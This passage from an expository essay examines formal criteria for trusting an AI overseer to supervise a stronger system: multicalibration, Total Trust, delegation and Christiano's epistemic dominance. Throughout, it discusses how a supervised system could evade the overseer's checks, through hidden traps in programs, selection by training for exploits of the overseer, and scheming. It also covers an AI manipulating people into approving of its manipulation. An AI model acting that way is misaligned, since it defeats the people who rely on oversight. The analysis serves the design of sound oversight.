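The strength of either guarantee depends on the class of tests. If the class contains only the test that selects every case, the base-rate forecaster passes. If it contains every possible function of the case, O can pass only by announcing the true probability given everything about the case. Tests that run quickly are a natural compromise, but they are not enough for the trapped programs of the preceding section because, as far as anyone knows, no quick test of the source code reveals whether a trap works. An overseer that gave every suspicious program the same base-rate probability would pass all the quick tests, while S knew exactly which programs were dangerous. Tests that use S's forecast would immediately reveal O's mistake, so the class should include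 them. This works only if S's stated forecast reflects what S knows, since a forecast that is always 0.5 gives the tests no information.

### What the guarantees cost

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that bringing multicalibration error down to ε takes about 1/ε³ cases, up to logarithmic factors. Plain calibration takes about 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes about a million cases instead of 10,000. The original 2018 algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷, or a hundred trillion. No method can improve on 1/ε³ in general, even for a yes-or-no outcome whose probability rises along a line.

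Adding tests requires little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. If the class is small and fixed, and its tests give yes-or-no answers that don't depend on O's forecast, the amount needed falls back to about 1/ε². k such tests split the cases into at most 2^k cells, and one can estimate the average outcome in each.

These figures assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones, which fails if S changes its behaviour in response to O. Online multicalibration covers any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an adversary. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, the best possible total error after T cases is about T^(2/3), and three tests are enough to make it this large if they can depend on O's forecast. They check whether the forecast is well above, well below or close to the true probability.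 The best rate for plain calibration is slightly lower, somewhere between T^0.54 and just under T^(2/3). Over a million cases, T^(2/3) is 10,000, an average error of 0.01. This average is small, but it allows thousands of false claims that O rated as nearly certain, so an S that needs only one bad approval could still get it.

Computation can be a tighter limit than data. The usual kind of method looks for a test that O fails, corrects O's forecasts and repeats. Suppose a test c, now with values between −1 and 1, has

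𝔼[c × (X − 𝔼_O[X])] = α.

Adding α × c to O's forecasts lowers the Brier score by at least α². The score cannot fall below zero, so an overseer that starts at 0.25 needs at most 2,500 such corrections to bring α to 0.01 or below on every test. In the example with independent errors, let c be 1 when S's result is positive and −1 when it is negative. Then α is 0.076, and one correction lowers O's score from 0.0475 to 0.041, with forecasts clipped to the range 0 to 1.

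The main difficulty is the computation needed to find the failing test. A class of 2¹⁰⁰ tests multiplies the data requirement by only about 70, but no computer could try them one at a time. A faster search has to use some structure in the class, and for rich classes a fast search may not exist.

If O sees S's forecast before giving its own, it can use a procedure that takes much less computation, which Foster and Hart call calibeating. O announces the average outcome of the earlier cases in which S gave the same forecast. In the long run, O's Brier score is then no worse than S's refinement score, so O benefits from how S sorts the cases and also corrects S's numbers. This holds for any sequence of outcomes and forecasts. O can also group cases by its own test result and S's forecast together. With the two tests, it would keep four running averages, and its score would approach 0.0355.

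All of these methods need the true outcomes, since without them O has no known errors to correct. An overseer could build a track record on cases that can be checked, but people would have to assume that it carries over to actions nobody can evaluate.

### When a good reasoner looks miscalibrated

A bad calibration record can also mislead. Psychologists often find that people's confidence exceeds the fraction of their answers that are right, and conclude that people are irrationally overconfident. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow directly, because rationality depends on how much confidence people's evidence supported, and the studies compare their confidence with the fraction true. Dawid's theorem doesn't justify the inference either. It implies that a coherent agent expects *itself* to be calibrated, but an observer who knows something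 the agent doesn't may expect otherwise.

One of Dorst's examples uses an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. The rational confidence in heads is 60% for each toss, but either all ten tosses will land heads or none will, so a rational forecaster is certain to be miscalibrated. An overseer can be in the same position when its judgments share an assumption. Suppose O approves 1,000 software patches based on one set of tests, and the patches all work if the tests are sound and all fail otherwise. If O is 90% confident that the tests are sound, it gives each patch a 90% chance of working, but the 1,000 outcomes provide only one independent test of its calibration.

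The choice of test questions also affects how well calibrated a forecaster appears. Dorst simulated a forecaster who knows the exact bias of every coin, with biases spread evenly between 50% and 100%. It was perfectly calibrated over all runs, but its average confidence was 72.7% in runs where only 60% of its guesses were right and 77% in runs where 90% were right. A low score comes partly from harder coins and partly from bad luck, and the forecaster can adjust its confidence only for the harder coins. An overseer will therefore tend to look overconfident on a test set made up of questions that it or similar models got wrong, even if its reasoning is perfect. For the same reason, the tests in a multicalibration class must not depend on the outcome, since every fallible forecaster would fail on the group "cases it got wrong".

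Dorst also asked 200 US residents which of two American cities was larger. On the questions that most people found hard, average confidence was 75.1%, but only 45.2% of answers were right. On the easy ones, average confidence was 84.7% and 92.1% of answers were right. Perfectly rational people would also show some overconfidence on hard questions and some underconfidence on easy ones. The participants departed substantially from what rational people would do, but by less than a comparison with perfect calibration suggests.

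Dorst's remedy is to predict how far a rational agent would stray from calibration on the test, and to compare the record with that prediction. For example, suppose an agent holds 50 opinions at 80% confidence, and an observer thinks the rational average confidence in them is equally likely to be anywhere from 60% to 99%. If 70% of the opinions turn out true, the observer's probability that the agent is substantially overconfident, meaning that the rational average is below 75%, rises from 37.5% to 78%. If the observer also knows that the test was tricky enough to lower the expected fraction true by ten points, the same result reduces that probability from 37.5% to 22%.

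Dorst accepts that calibration is a good guide to how wrong past judgments were and how to improve future ones. People who rely on O therefore have reason to correct its numbers if they find it miscalibrated, whether or not O was rational. But they can't infer from the miscalibration alone that O reasons badly or knows less than S. To infer that, they would first have to judge that their own confidence would match whatever O's evidence supports, and that the cases are independent once they know what it supports. The first judgment is already one about when to defer to O.

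## Comparing by willingness to defer: Reflection, Total Trust and delegated decisions

A track record covers only questions whose answers people have already found out. To rely on O for other questions, people have to judge in advance that its opinions are better than their own. Philosophers who study deference have tried to specify what this judgment commits someone to. On their approach, O knows better than the people at the vantage point if those people would defer to O. This criterion compares two sets of beliefs, so it also applies to actions whose results nobody will ever check.

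Let P be the vantage point's probabilities and P_O be O's, whatever they turn out to be. People usually have to decide whether to defer before they hear what O thinks.

### Reflection and modest experts

The obvious way to defer is to copy. The principle called Reflection requires that

P(· | P_O = ρ) = ρ,

where the dot stands for any proposition. On learning that O's probabilities are ρ, one adopts ρ. Someone who treats a weather forecaster this way and hears "60% chance of rain" becomes 60% confident of rain. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that this means deferring both to the forecaster's information and to her judgment, which is how she forms opinions from that information.

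Reflection fails if O might be modest, meaning that O is not certain that its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Suppose people will rely on the better of two reviewers, A and B, and nobody knows for sure which one is better. O is then "the better reviewer, whichever that is". Let ρ be A's opinions, and say that A is 90% confident of being the better reviewer. Reflection requires

P(P_O = ρ | P_O = ρ) = ρ(P_O = ρ) = 0.9.

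But the probability of anything given itself is 1. Nobody with coherent probabilities can satisfy Reflection while leaving open that O is modest.

An example from Dorst's *Evidence* shows how copying an expert's opinion can go wrong. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while her colleague is 50% confident that Imani is the expert and 50% confident that he is. The colleague then learns that the expert, whichever of them that is, is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. Only the colleague holds that opinion, so he must be the expert, and his confidence that Imani is the expert drops to 0 instead of matching the expert's 50%. By learning the expert's opinion, he gained information that the expert didn't have when forming it.

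A popular repair, New Reflection, gives the expert this missing information:

P(· | P_O = ρ) = ρ(· | P_O = ρ).

One now adopts the opinions O would have after learning that it is O. If reviewer A learned that A was the better reviewer, A would become certain of it, so the contradiction disappears.

However, New Reflection barely constrains the opinions O actually has. Dorst and colleagues show this with an example in which each candidate for the expert is 80% confident that the other one is the expert. If the candidates are the two reviewers, O gives "A is better" a probability of 0.2 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. From the vantage point, the probability is 0.5. New Reflection holds because either reviewer would become certain of the truth on learning that it was O. But suppose O has to bet on which reviewer is better, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. O expects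 to gain 0.6 but always loses 1. The people at the vantage point know all this in advance, and could expect to break even by choosing for themselves.

### Total Trust

Imani's colleague would have been safe with less exact news. Hearing that the expert is *at least* 50% confident in Imani rules out neither candidate, so the colleague stays at 50%. Hearing that the expert is at least 90% confident means that the expert is Imani, and the colleague goes to 100%. Either way the colleague ends up at or above the threshold. Dorst and colleagues turn this into a principle they call Total Trust:

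𝔼[X | 𝔼_O[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. If one learns that O's estimate is at least t, one's own estimate should be at least t. Applying the rule to −X gives the matching rule for "at most t". Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, restates the principle in terms of bets: on learning only that O would accept a certain bet, one should be willing to accept it too.

A modest overseer can pass. Suppose A is 90% confident of being the better reviewer and B is 80% confident of being the better one. O then gives "A is better" a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the vantage point again gives it 0.5. Let X be worth x if A is better and y if B is better, with x at least as large as y. O's estimate of X is

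0.9x + 0.1y if A is better, and 0.2x + 0.8y if B is better.

If only the higher estimate reaches the threshold t, then learning that O's estimate is at least t reveals that A is better. The vantage point's estimate becomes x, which is at least 0.9x + 0.1y and therefore at least t. If both estimates reach t, then learning that O's estimate is at least t adds no information. The vantage point's estimate stays at 0.5x + 0.5y, which is at least 0.2x + 0.8y and therefore at least t. The same argument works when y is larger.

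Total trust also depends on the vantage point's own beliefs. Someone already 95% confident that A is better could not totally trust this O, because O always gives B at least a 10% chance of being better and this person gives it only 5%.

### Deferring opinions and delegating decisions

Dorst and colleagues prove that someone totally trusts O exactly when, for any set of options, they expect to do at least as well by letting O choose as by picking any one option themselves. Good's theorem gives the same expectation about letting one's own better-informed self choose, but O may start from different beliefs and draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

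With two options, a and b, one direction of the proof is short. Suppose the vantage point would choose a. Delegating changes the outcome only when O chooses b, and O does that only if 𝔼_O[U(b) − U(a)] ≥ 0. Total Trust then gives

𝔼[U(b) − U(a) | O chooses b] ≥ 0,

so the switch never loses anything in expectation.

With more options, suppose the vantage point expects some option to beat O's choices. Total Trust then implies that O expects the same under at least one of its possible opinions, which can happen because a modest O is unsure what it will choose. Some pair of option and possible opinion gives the largest estimate of an option's lead over O's choices. Whenever O's estimate of that option's lead is this high, O would choose that option (ignoring ties), so the true lead is 0. This contradicts Total Trust, because O's estimate is positive.

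For the other direction, suppose Total Trust fails, so that for some X and t the vantage point expects X to be worth less than t when O's estimate is at least t. If O chooses between X and a fixed payment just below t, it takes X in exactly the cases where the vantage point expects X to be worth less than the payment. The vantage point would do better by always taking the payment.

Trusting O's probabilities does not guarantee willingness to delegate decisions to O. Dorst had conjectured that a weaker principle, which covers only the probabilities and conditional probabilities of propositions, would also be equivalent to delegation. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possible worlds, in which O is offered a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13.

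| Whose beliefs | World 1 (pays 29) | World 2 (pays −3) | World 3 (pays −13) | Estimate of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage point | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| O, in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| O, in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| O, in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The vantage point trusts O on every proposition here, yet O would accept the gamble in every world, and the vantage point expects the gamble to lose. An overseer has to estimate how good actions are, and such estimates combine many probabilities, so trusting O on each yes-or-no question separately does not justify trusting its rewards.

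Some overseers can't be totally trusted by anyone who gives each of their possible opinions some chance of being the actual one. In another three-world example from the same paper, a gamble pays 5, −1 or −10, and O's estimates of it in the three worlds are −0.25, 0.125 and −4. O likes the gamble only in world 2, where it loses. The problem goes away if O, in world 2, moves a sixteenth of its total probability from world 1 to world 3. Someone who finds the three worlds equally likely can then trust O on everything. The general condition for total trust is that each opinion O might have must be a weighted average of what O would think if it knew that this opinion was its own and the other opinions that O, holding this one, thinks it might have. The beliefs of the person deciding whether to trust O must also be a weighted average of O's possible opinions. In Molinari's example, three scientists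 are each 80% confident of being the most accurate and give each of the others 10%. Someone can totally trust the most accurate scientist, whoever that is, exactly when they give each of the three at least a 10% chance of being the most accurate.

### More accurate on every measure

Dorst and colleagues also prove that, for any single quantity X, the vantage point totally trusts O's estimate of X exactly when it expects that estimate to be at least as accurate as its own on every proper scoring rule for estimates.

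The word "every" is essential, because a good expected Brier score does not show that it is safe to let O decide. Suppose the vantage point gives three worlds probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In worlds 1 and 2, O gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0. In world 3, O's probabilities match the vantage point's. Calculated with the vantage point's probabilities, O's expected Brier score is at least as good as the vantage point's on every proposition, and better on some. On whether world 1 is actual, O's expected score is 0.165 and the vantage point's is 0.24. But conditional on O being 90% confident of world 1, the vantage point's probability for world 1 is only 0.8. Suppose a bet gains 1 if world 1 is actual and loses 5 otherwise. O accepts it only when 90% confident of world 1, and by the vantage point's probabilities, letting O decide loses 0.1 on average.

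Dorst and colleagues prove these results only for finite sets of worlds. Molinari makes the same assumption but extends Total Trust to agents with imprecise beliefs. He proves that such agents defer to their better-informed selves, even though they may sometimes pay to avoid free evidence.

### Trust on some questions only

Few overseers deserve deference about everything. Total Trust can also hold for a limited range of quantities, and it is then not equivalent to Reflection, even if O is certain of its own expertise. The post *Local Trust*, which explains the theory and relates it to oversight, gives the example of Alice, a forecaster whose rain forecasts have the following record.

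| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Suppose it rains 40% of the time overall. When Alice's forecast is at least 75%, it rains 75% of the time, and the condition for Total Trust also holds at the other thresholds, so someone who knows this record totally trusts Alice about rain. But they don't satisfy Reflection, because when they hear her forecast "75%" they become only 70% confident of rain.

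Suppose a bet gains 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it does not, so it is worth taking only if the probability of rain is above 72%. Someone who must decide without Alice rejects it and gets 0. If they let Alice decide, she accepts when her forecast is 75% or 100%, which earns them 1.2 on average. If they hear her forecast and then decide for themselves, they accept only at 100% and earn about 1.87 on average. They would therefore rather use Alice's opinions than their own earlier ones, but they do best by combining her forecast with what they know about her. Their trust covers only bets on rain alone. If this bet were cancelled unless Alice's forecast was 75%, she would accept it and they would not.

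O may also lack a fact that the vantage point has. In Elga's example, a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds. The person who did the seeding should not copy her 5%. They can still defer to her judgment by asking what she would say if she knew. Elga calls an advisor one treats like this a guru:

P(H | O has ρ) = ρ(H | K),

where H is the proposition in question and K is whatever the vantage point knows and O does not. People who rely on an AI overseer can often simply give it the missing fact. If they keep it secret, as they might when the case is a planted test, they should not take O's estimate at face value.

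Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, it would be sensible to conclude that something was wrong with the forecaster. Total Trust is open to the same worry because it covers every threshold, including extreme ones. If S could find an answer that made O malfunction, O's highest estimates might be the least trustworthy.

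### Predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, has a related standard for comparing minds. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to a person if that person cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should expect its estimate to be 10% too high, since the superintelligence could have made that correction itself. Arbital compares this to stock prices, which may be wrong even though nobody can predict whether they are too high or too low.

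The simplest formal version is

𝔼[𝔼_O[X]] = 𝔼[X],

meaning that the vantage point expects O's estimate to equal its own on average. Dorst and colleagues' examples show that this neither implies Total Trust nor follows from it. When A is 90% confident of being the better reviewer and B is 80% confident, the vantage point expects O's probability for A to average 0.55. That is a predictable error of 0.05, but Total Trust holds. When each reviewer is 80% confident in the other one, O's probability averages exactly 0.5. There is no predictable error on average, though O is always on the wrong side.

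We could instead require that O's errors stay unpredictable even to someone who has heard its estimate. That excludes the reviewers who are always wrong, but it amounts to requiring Reflection for each quantity. Alice would fail because her forecasts of 75% are predictably 5 points too high. Many overseers that people have good reason to put in charge would fail too.

### Delegation needs shared aims

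The equivalence between trust and delegation assumes that O chooses whatever it expects to be best by the vantage point's own standards, but a real overseer may have other aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies delegation to an agent whose values and beliefs may both differ from one's own. It proves, under some assumptions about the available actions, that preferring to delegate *every* decision requires near-perfect alignment. If the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, it must prefer one action to another whenever the person delegating would do so after learning those beliefs and values.

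Better information does not always make up for different aims. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it closed gives 0. A person who always opens it gets 2 on average. An agent who has seen one of the values that the box does not contain could raise this average to 2.33 by choosing for that person. But the agent's own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than the person's, with equal probability. When the agent follows its own interest, the person's average falls to 1.92, so delegating is worse for them than always opening the box.

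Limited delegation can still be reasonable when the principal and agent disagree considerably, but Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable agent may face different decisions from those its principal would have faced. For instance, it may have manipulative options that people lack. Its accuracy on the principal's usual problems is then a poor guide to what will happen once it takes over.

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses "deferring" much more broadly, to mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. The systems would need to have good judgment on questions where feedback is poor and not be secretly working against people. Redwood Research expects deference on particular tasks to matter well before full deference. It also recommends handing over to systems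 only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, partly because more capable ones are more likely to be scheming. An overseer chosen only for its better beliefs might therefore be a worse choice than a less knowledgeable one.

### Trust won by persuasion

Total Trust describes what the people at the vantage point believe, and they could believe it for bad reasons. If O had talked them into trusting it, every formula above could still hold. Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* looks for conditions under which people would trust an AI system because it reasons well rather than because it is persuasive. Demski uses "endorsement" for expecting to adopt another's beliefs on learning them, which is the same condition as Reflection. Legitimacy, the ideal that endorsement should aim for, is reasoning that is actually good.

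Demski argues that developers should not build a system to maximise endorsement, because the system that scored highest would probably exploit a flaw in how people decide whom to believe. The same problem can affect a system's trust in its own future opinions. Suppose an AI fully endorses whatever it will believe after people retrain it. If it predicts they will later say it should have shut down, it shuts down now, which is useful. But if it can manipulate them into approving of the manipulation, it will count that feedback as equally good. Demski thinks the AI should endorse its future beliefs only to the extent that they come from a legitimate process.

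Demski's marks of legitimate reasoning include logical validity, surviving attempts at refutation, not aiming at a conclusion fixed in advance, and using methods that have worked where people could check them. Demski does not expect a simple formula to capture them all and hopes that people and AI systems can refine the notion together. One commenter doubts that this process would settle on one answer, since people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy. Even without an agreed definition, people can avoid the most obvious trap by basing their trust in O on evidence that neither O nor S could have shaped.

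### What S can still add

Total Trust compares O with the vantage point, but oversight requires comparing O with S, and the two comparisons can differ. In the earlier example of two tests with independent errors, someone who starts at 50% totally trusts both O and S about the claim and would prefer O's decisions to S's in every case. But O doesn't have S's test result, and a negative one would lower O's estimate from 0.95 to 0.68.

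One could use S's beliefs as the vantage point and check whether S would defer to O. If S had a negative result, learning that O's result was positive would raise S's probability only to 0.68, so S does not totally trust O. If S's result were a noisy copy of O's, S's probability would rise to 0.95. This test gives the right answer in both cases, but only because S reasons correctly. An overconfident S might refuse to defer to an overseer that knew better.

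Total Trust does give people at an outside vantage point some protection against what S knows. Dorst and colleagues show that if the trust covers every quantity, it survives learning any fact q, provided that O's estimate takes q into account:

𝔼[X | q and 𝔼_O[X | q] ≥ t] ≥ t.

Let q be the fact that S's test was negative. If O learns q, it lowers its estimate to 0.68, and people can still trust it. If people learn q and O does not, Total Trust gives them no reason to accept O's estimate of 0.95.

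## Epistemic dominance: trusting the overseer whatever one learns about both sets of beliefs

Total Trust can break down when people learn something about S's beliefs that O does not know. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* proposes a stronger criterion that rules this out. O epistemically dominates S if people would accept O's estimates whatever they learned about the beliefs of either side:

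𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼_O, 𝔼_S)] = 𝔼[𝔼_O[X] | Φ(𝔼_O, 𝔼_S)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

### Reading the formula

The people at the vantage point don't yet know what O and S believe, but they can form an expectation of O's estimate of X. We can picture O's beliefs as a table with one number for each quantity, and S's beliefs as another. Φ is a yes-or-no property of the two tables, such as "O gives the claim a probability above 0.9 and S gives it one below 0.2". The left side is what these people would expect X to be if they learned only that Φ holds, and the right side is what they would then expect O's estimate of X to be. X has to be bounded, or stay between fixed limits, so that these expectations exist.

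The right side uses the estimate O already has, without O being told about Φ, so O must already have taken into account whatever people could infer about X from the two tables. If people learn that O's estimate is about 0.8 and S's is about 0.3, they should expect X to be about 0.8, not 0.3 or something in between.

By "nice", Christiano means roughly that Φ is simple to define and "open in the product topology". The second condition means that whenever Φ holds, finitely many entries in the tables, each known to within some margin, are enough to establish it. "O's estimate is between 0.79 and 0.81" qualifies. "O's estimate is exactly 0.8" doesn't, because no measurement with a margin of error could establish it. Nor does "O gives every claim on this infinite list a probability above 0.99", because establishing it would require checking infinitely many entries. The condition therefore limits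 Φ to things people could find out by questioning O and S for a finite time.

Self-reference is a harder problem. Let X be 1 if O's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Whatever O's estimate is, it is wrong by at least 0.5, and anyone who learns which side of 0.5 it falls on knows the direction of the error, so no overseer can meet the criterion for this X. The jump at 0.5 causes the problem. If X were 1 minus O's estimate, O could answer 0.5 and be right. Christiano regards continuity, which excludes such jumps, as the minimum condition for avoiding paradox. He isn't sure the definition is right for quantities that concern O's or S's own behaviour.

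### Earlier criteria as special cases

Different choices of Φ give back several of the earlier criteria. If Φ is a property that always holds, the formula becomes 𝔼[X] = 𝔼[𝔼_O[X]], so people can't predict the average direction of O's errors. If Φ is the property that O's estimate is close to v, the right side is close to v too, and

𝔼[X | 𝔼_O[X] ≈ v] ≈ v.

This is a form of calibration, but nobody has counted any outcomes. It describes what people expect O's record would show. Adding S's forecast to Φ gives

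𝔼[X | 𝔼_O[X] ≈ o, 𝔼_S[X] ≈ s] ≈ o,

which is DeGroot and Fienberg's condition for a second forecast to be superfluous. Because 𝔼 is the judge here, the condition applies even to questions that nobody will ever settle. The price is that if the people at the vantage point are mistaken, no outcomes will correct them.

Φ can also concern S's beliefs about other questions. Take the programs with hidden traps, and suppose that S answers 0.5 whenever someone asks it whether a program is safe. O gives every suspicious program a 0.9 chance of being safe, which is right on average. O is then calibrated given S's forecast, because that forecast never varies. But S also has beliefs about particular inputs. Let Φ be the property that S gives some input a probability above 0.99 of setting off the trap. People who learned this would think the program almost certainly dangerous, while O's estimate would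 still be 0.9, so O does not dominate S. (This assumes that there is some way of reading S's belief about the input, which S may not state.)

Multiplying both sides by the probability of Φ gives

𝔼[1(Φ) × (X − 𝔼_O[X])] = 0,

where 1(Φ) is 1 if Φ holds and 0 otherwise. This resembles multicalibration, with the properties Φ as the tests, but the error has to be exactly zero and the condition covers every quantity at once. Multicalibration with a small permitted error can overlook rare cases. If Φ has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and O's estimate is 0.95 where people would say 0.05, this adds only 0.0009 to the multicalibration error. Dominance depends on the full gap of 0.9. The difference matters because S may be able to make the rare case common. If S decides what to submit by looking at the two tables, and its rule is a nice property, then "S submits this" is one of the properties Φ, and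 people can accept O's estimates of whatever S submits.

Dominance also implies Total Trust. Let Φ be the property that O's estimate of X is above t. The right side of the formula is then above t, so the left side is too:

𝔼[X | 𝔼_O[X] > t] > t.

Applying this condition to thresholds just below t gives the "at least t" condition of Total Trust. Dorst and colleagues proved an equivalence for finite sets of worlds, which implies that people who think O dominates S would let O choose for them from any set of options, if O chose by their standards.

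### When O has seen everything S has seen

Informativeness can be enough for dominance. Suppose that O starts from the beliefs 𝔼 and updates them perfectly on its evidence, and that O's partition is finer than S's. In each cell c of O's partition, O's estimate is 𝔼[X | c]. O's evidence determines both tables, so they stay the same throughout c, and Φ holds either everywhere in c or nowhere in it. Therefore

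𝔼[X | Φ] = Σ_c P(c | Φ) × 𝔼[X | c] = 𝔼[𝔼_O[X] | Φ],

where the sum runs over the cells in which Φ holds. This is the law of iterated expectations: the average of the averages in each cell is the overall average. The argument doesn't depend on how S reasons. S may have a different prior or draw bad inferences, provided that O's evidence settles what S believes.

In the example of two tests with independent errors, an overseer that sees both results dominates S, but one that sees only its own test does not. Let Φ be the property that S's estimate is below 0.5, which means that S's test was negative. Claims with this property are true 10% of the time. On these claims, the first overseer's estimates average 0.10, as they should, but the second's average 0.176.

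The case where S's result is O's result, flipped with probability 1/18, is less obvious. O's estimates of whether claims are true pass every check, because once O's result is known, S's gives no further information about whether a claim is true. But dominance covers every quantity, including S's result. When O's own test is positive, O assigns probability 17/18 to S's being positive too. Someone who learns that S's estimate is below 0.5 knows that S's result was negative, so they should not adopt O's probability.

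The same argument works for any of S's estimates. Let X be S's estimate of some quantity, and suppose people learn that X is about s and that O's estimate of X is about o. The left side of the formula is then about s and the right side about o, so s and o must be about equal. An overseer that dominates S on every quantity must therefore know what S believes. One could relax this requirement by restricting X to quantities that bear on how good S's action is, but not if later evidence might make S's redundant information useful.

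This proof doesn't cover the trapped program, where O has the data but can't work out what follows from it. The definition still applies there, because it compares beliefs regardless of how they were formed.

### A trustworthy overseer that fails

Dominance implies Total Trust, but the converse does not hold. Christiano's post does not make this comparison, but a short calculation with the two reviewers from the previous section establishes the result. O is again the better of A, who is 90% confident of being the better reviewer, and B, who is 80% confident of the same. People who are undecided between them totally trust O.

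Let X be 1 if A is the better reviewer and 0 if B is, and let Φ be the property that O's estimate of X is above 0.85. Only A has such a high estimate, so if Φ holds, O must be A. Then

𝔼[X | Φ] = 1, but 𝔼[𝔼_O[X] | Φ] = 0.9.

O does not dominate any S from this vantage point, even one that knows nothing. The niceness condition doesn't exclude the example, because knowing one estimate to within 0.04 is enough to establish Φ.

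The reason is O's modesty, meaning its uncertainty about its own estimates. Replacing S's estimate with O's own in the argument above shows that dominance requires O to know its own estimates. If A is better, O's estimate of X is 0.9. But O still gives a 10% chance that B is the better reviewer, in which case its estimate would be 0.2, so O's expectation of its own estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

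This failure need not make O dangerous, because O errs only on the side of caution here. Suppose a bet gains 1 if A is better and loses 19 otherwise, so that it is worth taking only if the probability that A is better exceeds 95%. O always declines and gets 0, which is the best people could do if they decided before hearing O's estimate. If they heard the estimate first, they could take the bet whenever it was 0.9 and earn 0.5 on average. Total Trust makes O's estimate better than people's prior opinion, whereas dominance means they would have no reason to depart from the estimate after hearing it.

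An overseer can fail to dominate for reasons other than modesty. Alice, the forecaster in *Local Trust*, deserves total trust about rain but does not dominate anyone, because it rains only 70% of the time when she forecasts 75%.

An obvious repair is to tell O about Φ as well, replacing 𝔼_O[X] on the right side with 𝔼_O[X | Φ], but this has the same flaw as New Reflection. The reviewers who are each 80% confident that the *other* one is better pass the repaired test, although O is always on the wrong side. The more sensible reviewers still fail it when Φ is the property that always holds, because O's estimate of X is too high on average.

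One could instead add S's beliefs to Total Trust:

𝔼[X | 𝔼_O[X] ≥ t and Ψ(𝔼_S)] ≥ t,

where Ψ is any nice property of S's table alone, and the same holds for −X. The 90% and 80% reviewers pass if S knows nothing about which of them is better. The overseer in the example of independent tests fails, as it should, because O's estimate is 0.95 when the probability given S's negative result is 0.68. This version gives up the exact match between O's estimate and people's own, but it keeps the comparison with S.

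### Why settle for a subjective criterion?

Dominance depends on 𝔼, so it establishes that certain people should trust O over S. It doesn't establish that O is in fact better informed, because those people could be wrong.

Christiano answers that the subjective version is enough to address the original worry. People study AI safety because they have reasons to expect something bad to happen. If S devises a plan to trick O, but O dominates S from these people's point of view, they don't expect the plan to succeed. They would then no longer have this reason to expect something bad, though bad things might still happen and people should keep looking for other reasons to expect them.

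A commenter asked whether "don't expect" just means a probability below one half. Christiano replied that the condition is much stronger. Let X be 1 if running S's design leads to a disaster, and let Φ be the property that S gives a high probability to the design containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take over the computer. If O dominates S and O's estimates of disaster average 1% in such cases, then people who learn Φ must also put the risk at 1%, so O's estimates must already account for the danger from a backdoor. By the same reasoning, Christiano argues, if O dominates S, then O also knows when a design exploits a predictable flaw in O's thinking, such as a habit of overlooking certain consequences.

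The criterion also covers everything people could learn about the two tables through any finite investigation, not only what they currently know. If some further question to O or S would give them reason to reject one of O's estimates, the criterion fails even if no one has asked it. It doesn't cover other sources of information, so a third agent's opinion or a new experiment could change people's minds about X without counting against O's dominance of S.

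O may dominate a program picked at random but not one that training selects. Suppose people and O agree that one program in a million would get past O's checks and do harm. If training tries ten million programs, about ten of them would be of this kind, and training may select one because it favours programs that exploit O. Christiano proposes applying the criterion to the whole process, including the search, so that O's estimate has to reflect how the program was chosen.

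### Facts that only the vantage point knows

A second objection is that dominance requires O to know every fact the people at the vantage point know. Suppose they have just tossed a coin and seen heads, and let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. O hasn't seen the coin, so its estimate of X is 0.5, while theirs is 1. Dominance fails, although the coin has nothing to do with O's ability to supervise S.

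Christiano accepts that whether an overseer meets the criterion depends on whose beliefs are used to assess it. From his vantage point, a debate between AI systems might meet it if he is the judge, but if Alice is the judge, it can't unless he thinks she knows everything he knows. Google engineers could conclude that an AI they built serves its users' interests reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. Christiano thinks this is normal for any product. The engineers can also build the AI to defer to its users where they disagree, though somebody's beliefs still have to settle the matter.

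The commenter who raised the coin problem, in the form of a random number that someone has just thought up, suggested a weaker condition:

𝔼[X | 𝔼_O[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼_O[X], Φ(𝔼_O, 𝔼_S)].

People now only need to find that, once they have heard O's estimate, nothing else about the two tables changes their own estimate. They no longer have to adopt O's. The coin case now satisfies the condition, because both sides of the equation are 1.

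Christiano replied with an example that still defeats it. Let Y be a bit that people know and O doesn't. Let Z[0] and Z[1] be two quantities that O and S know but people find hard to estimate, and let X = Z[Y]. For example, suppose there are two software patches, 0 and 1. People have decided to install patch 1 but haven't told O which they chose, and O thinks they are equally likely to install either. Z[0] and Z[1] are each 1 if the corresponding patch is secure and 0 if not, so X is whether the patch people install is secure. People think each patch is equally likely to be secure, independently of the other.

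| Patch 0 | Patch 1 | O's estimate of X | Actual X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Insecure | 0 | 0 |
| Insecure | Secure | 0.5 | 1 |
| Secure | Insecure | 0.5 | 0 |
| Secure | Secure | 1 | 1 |

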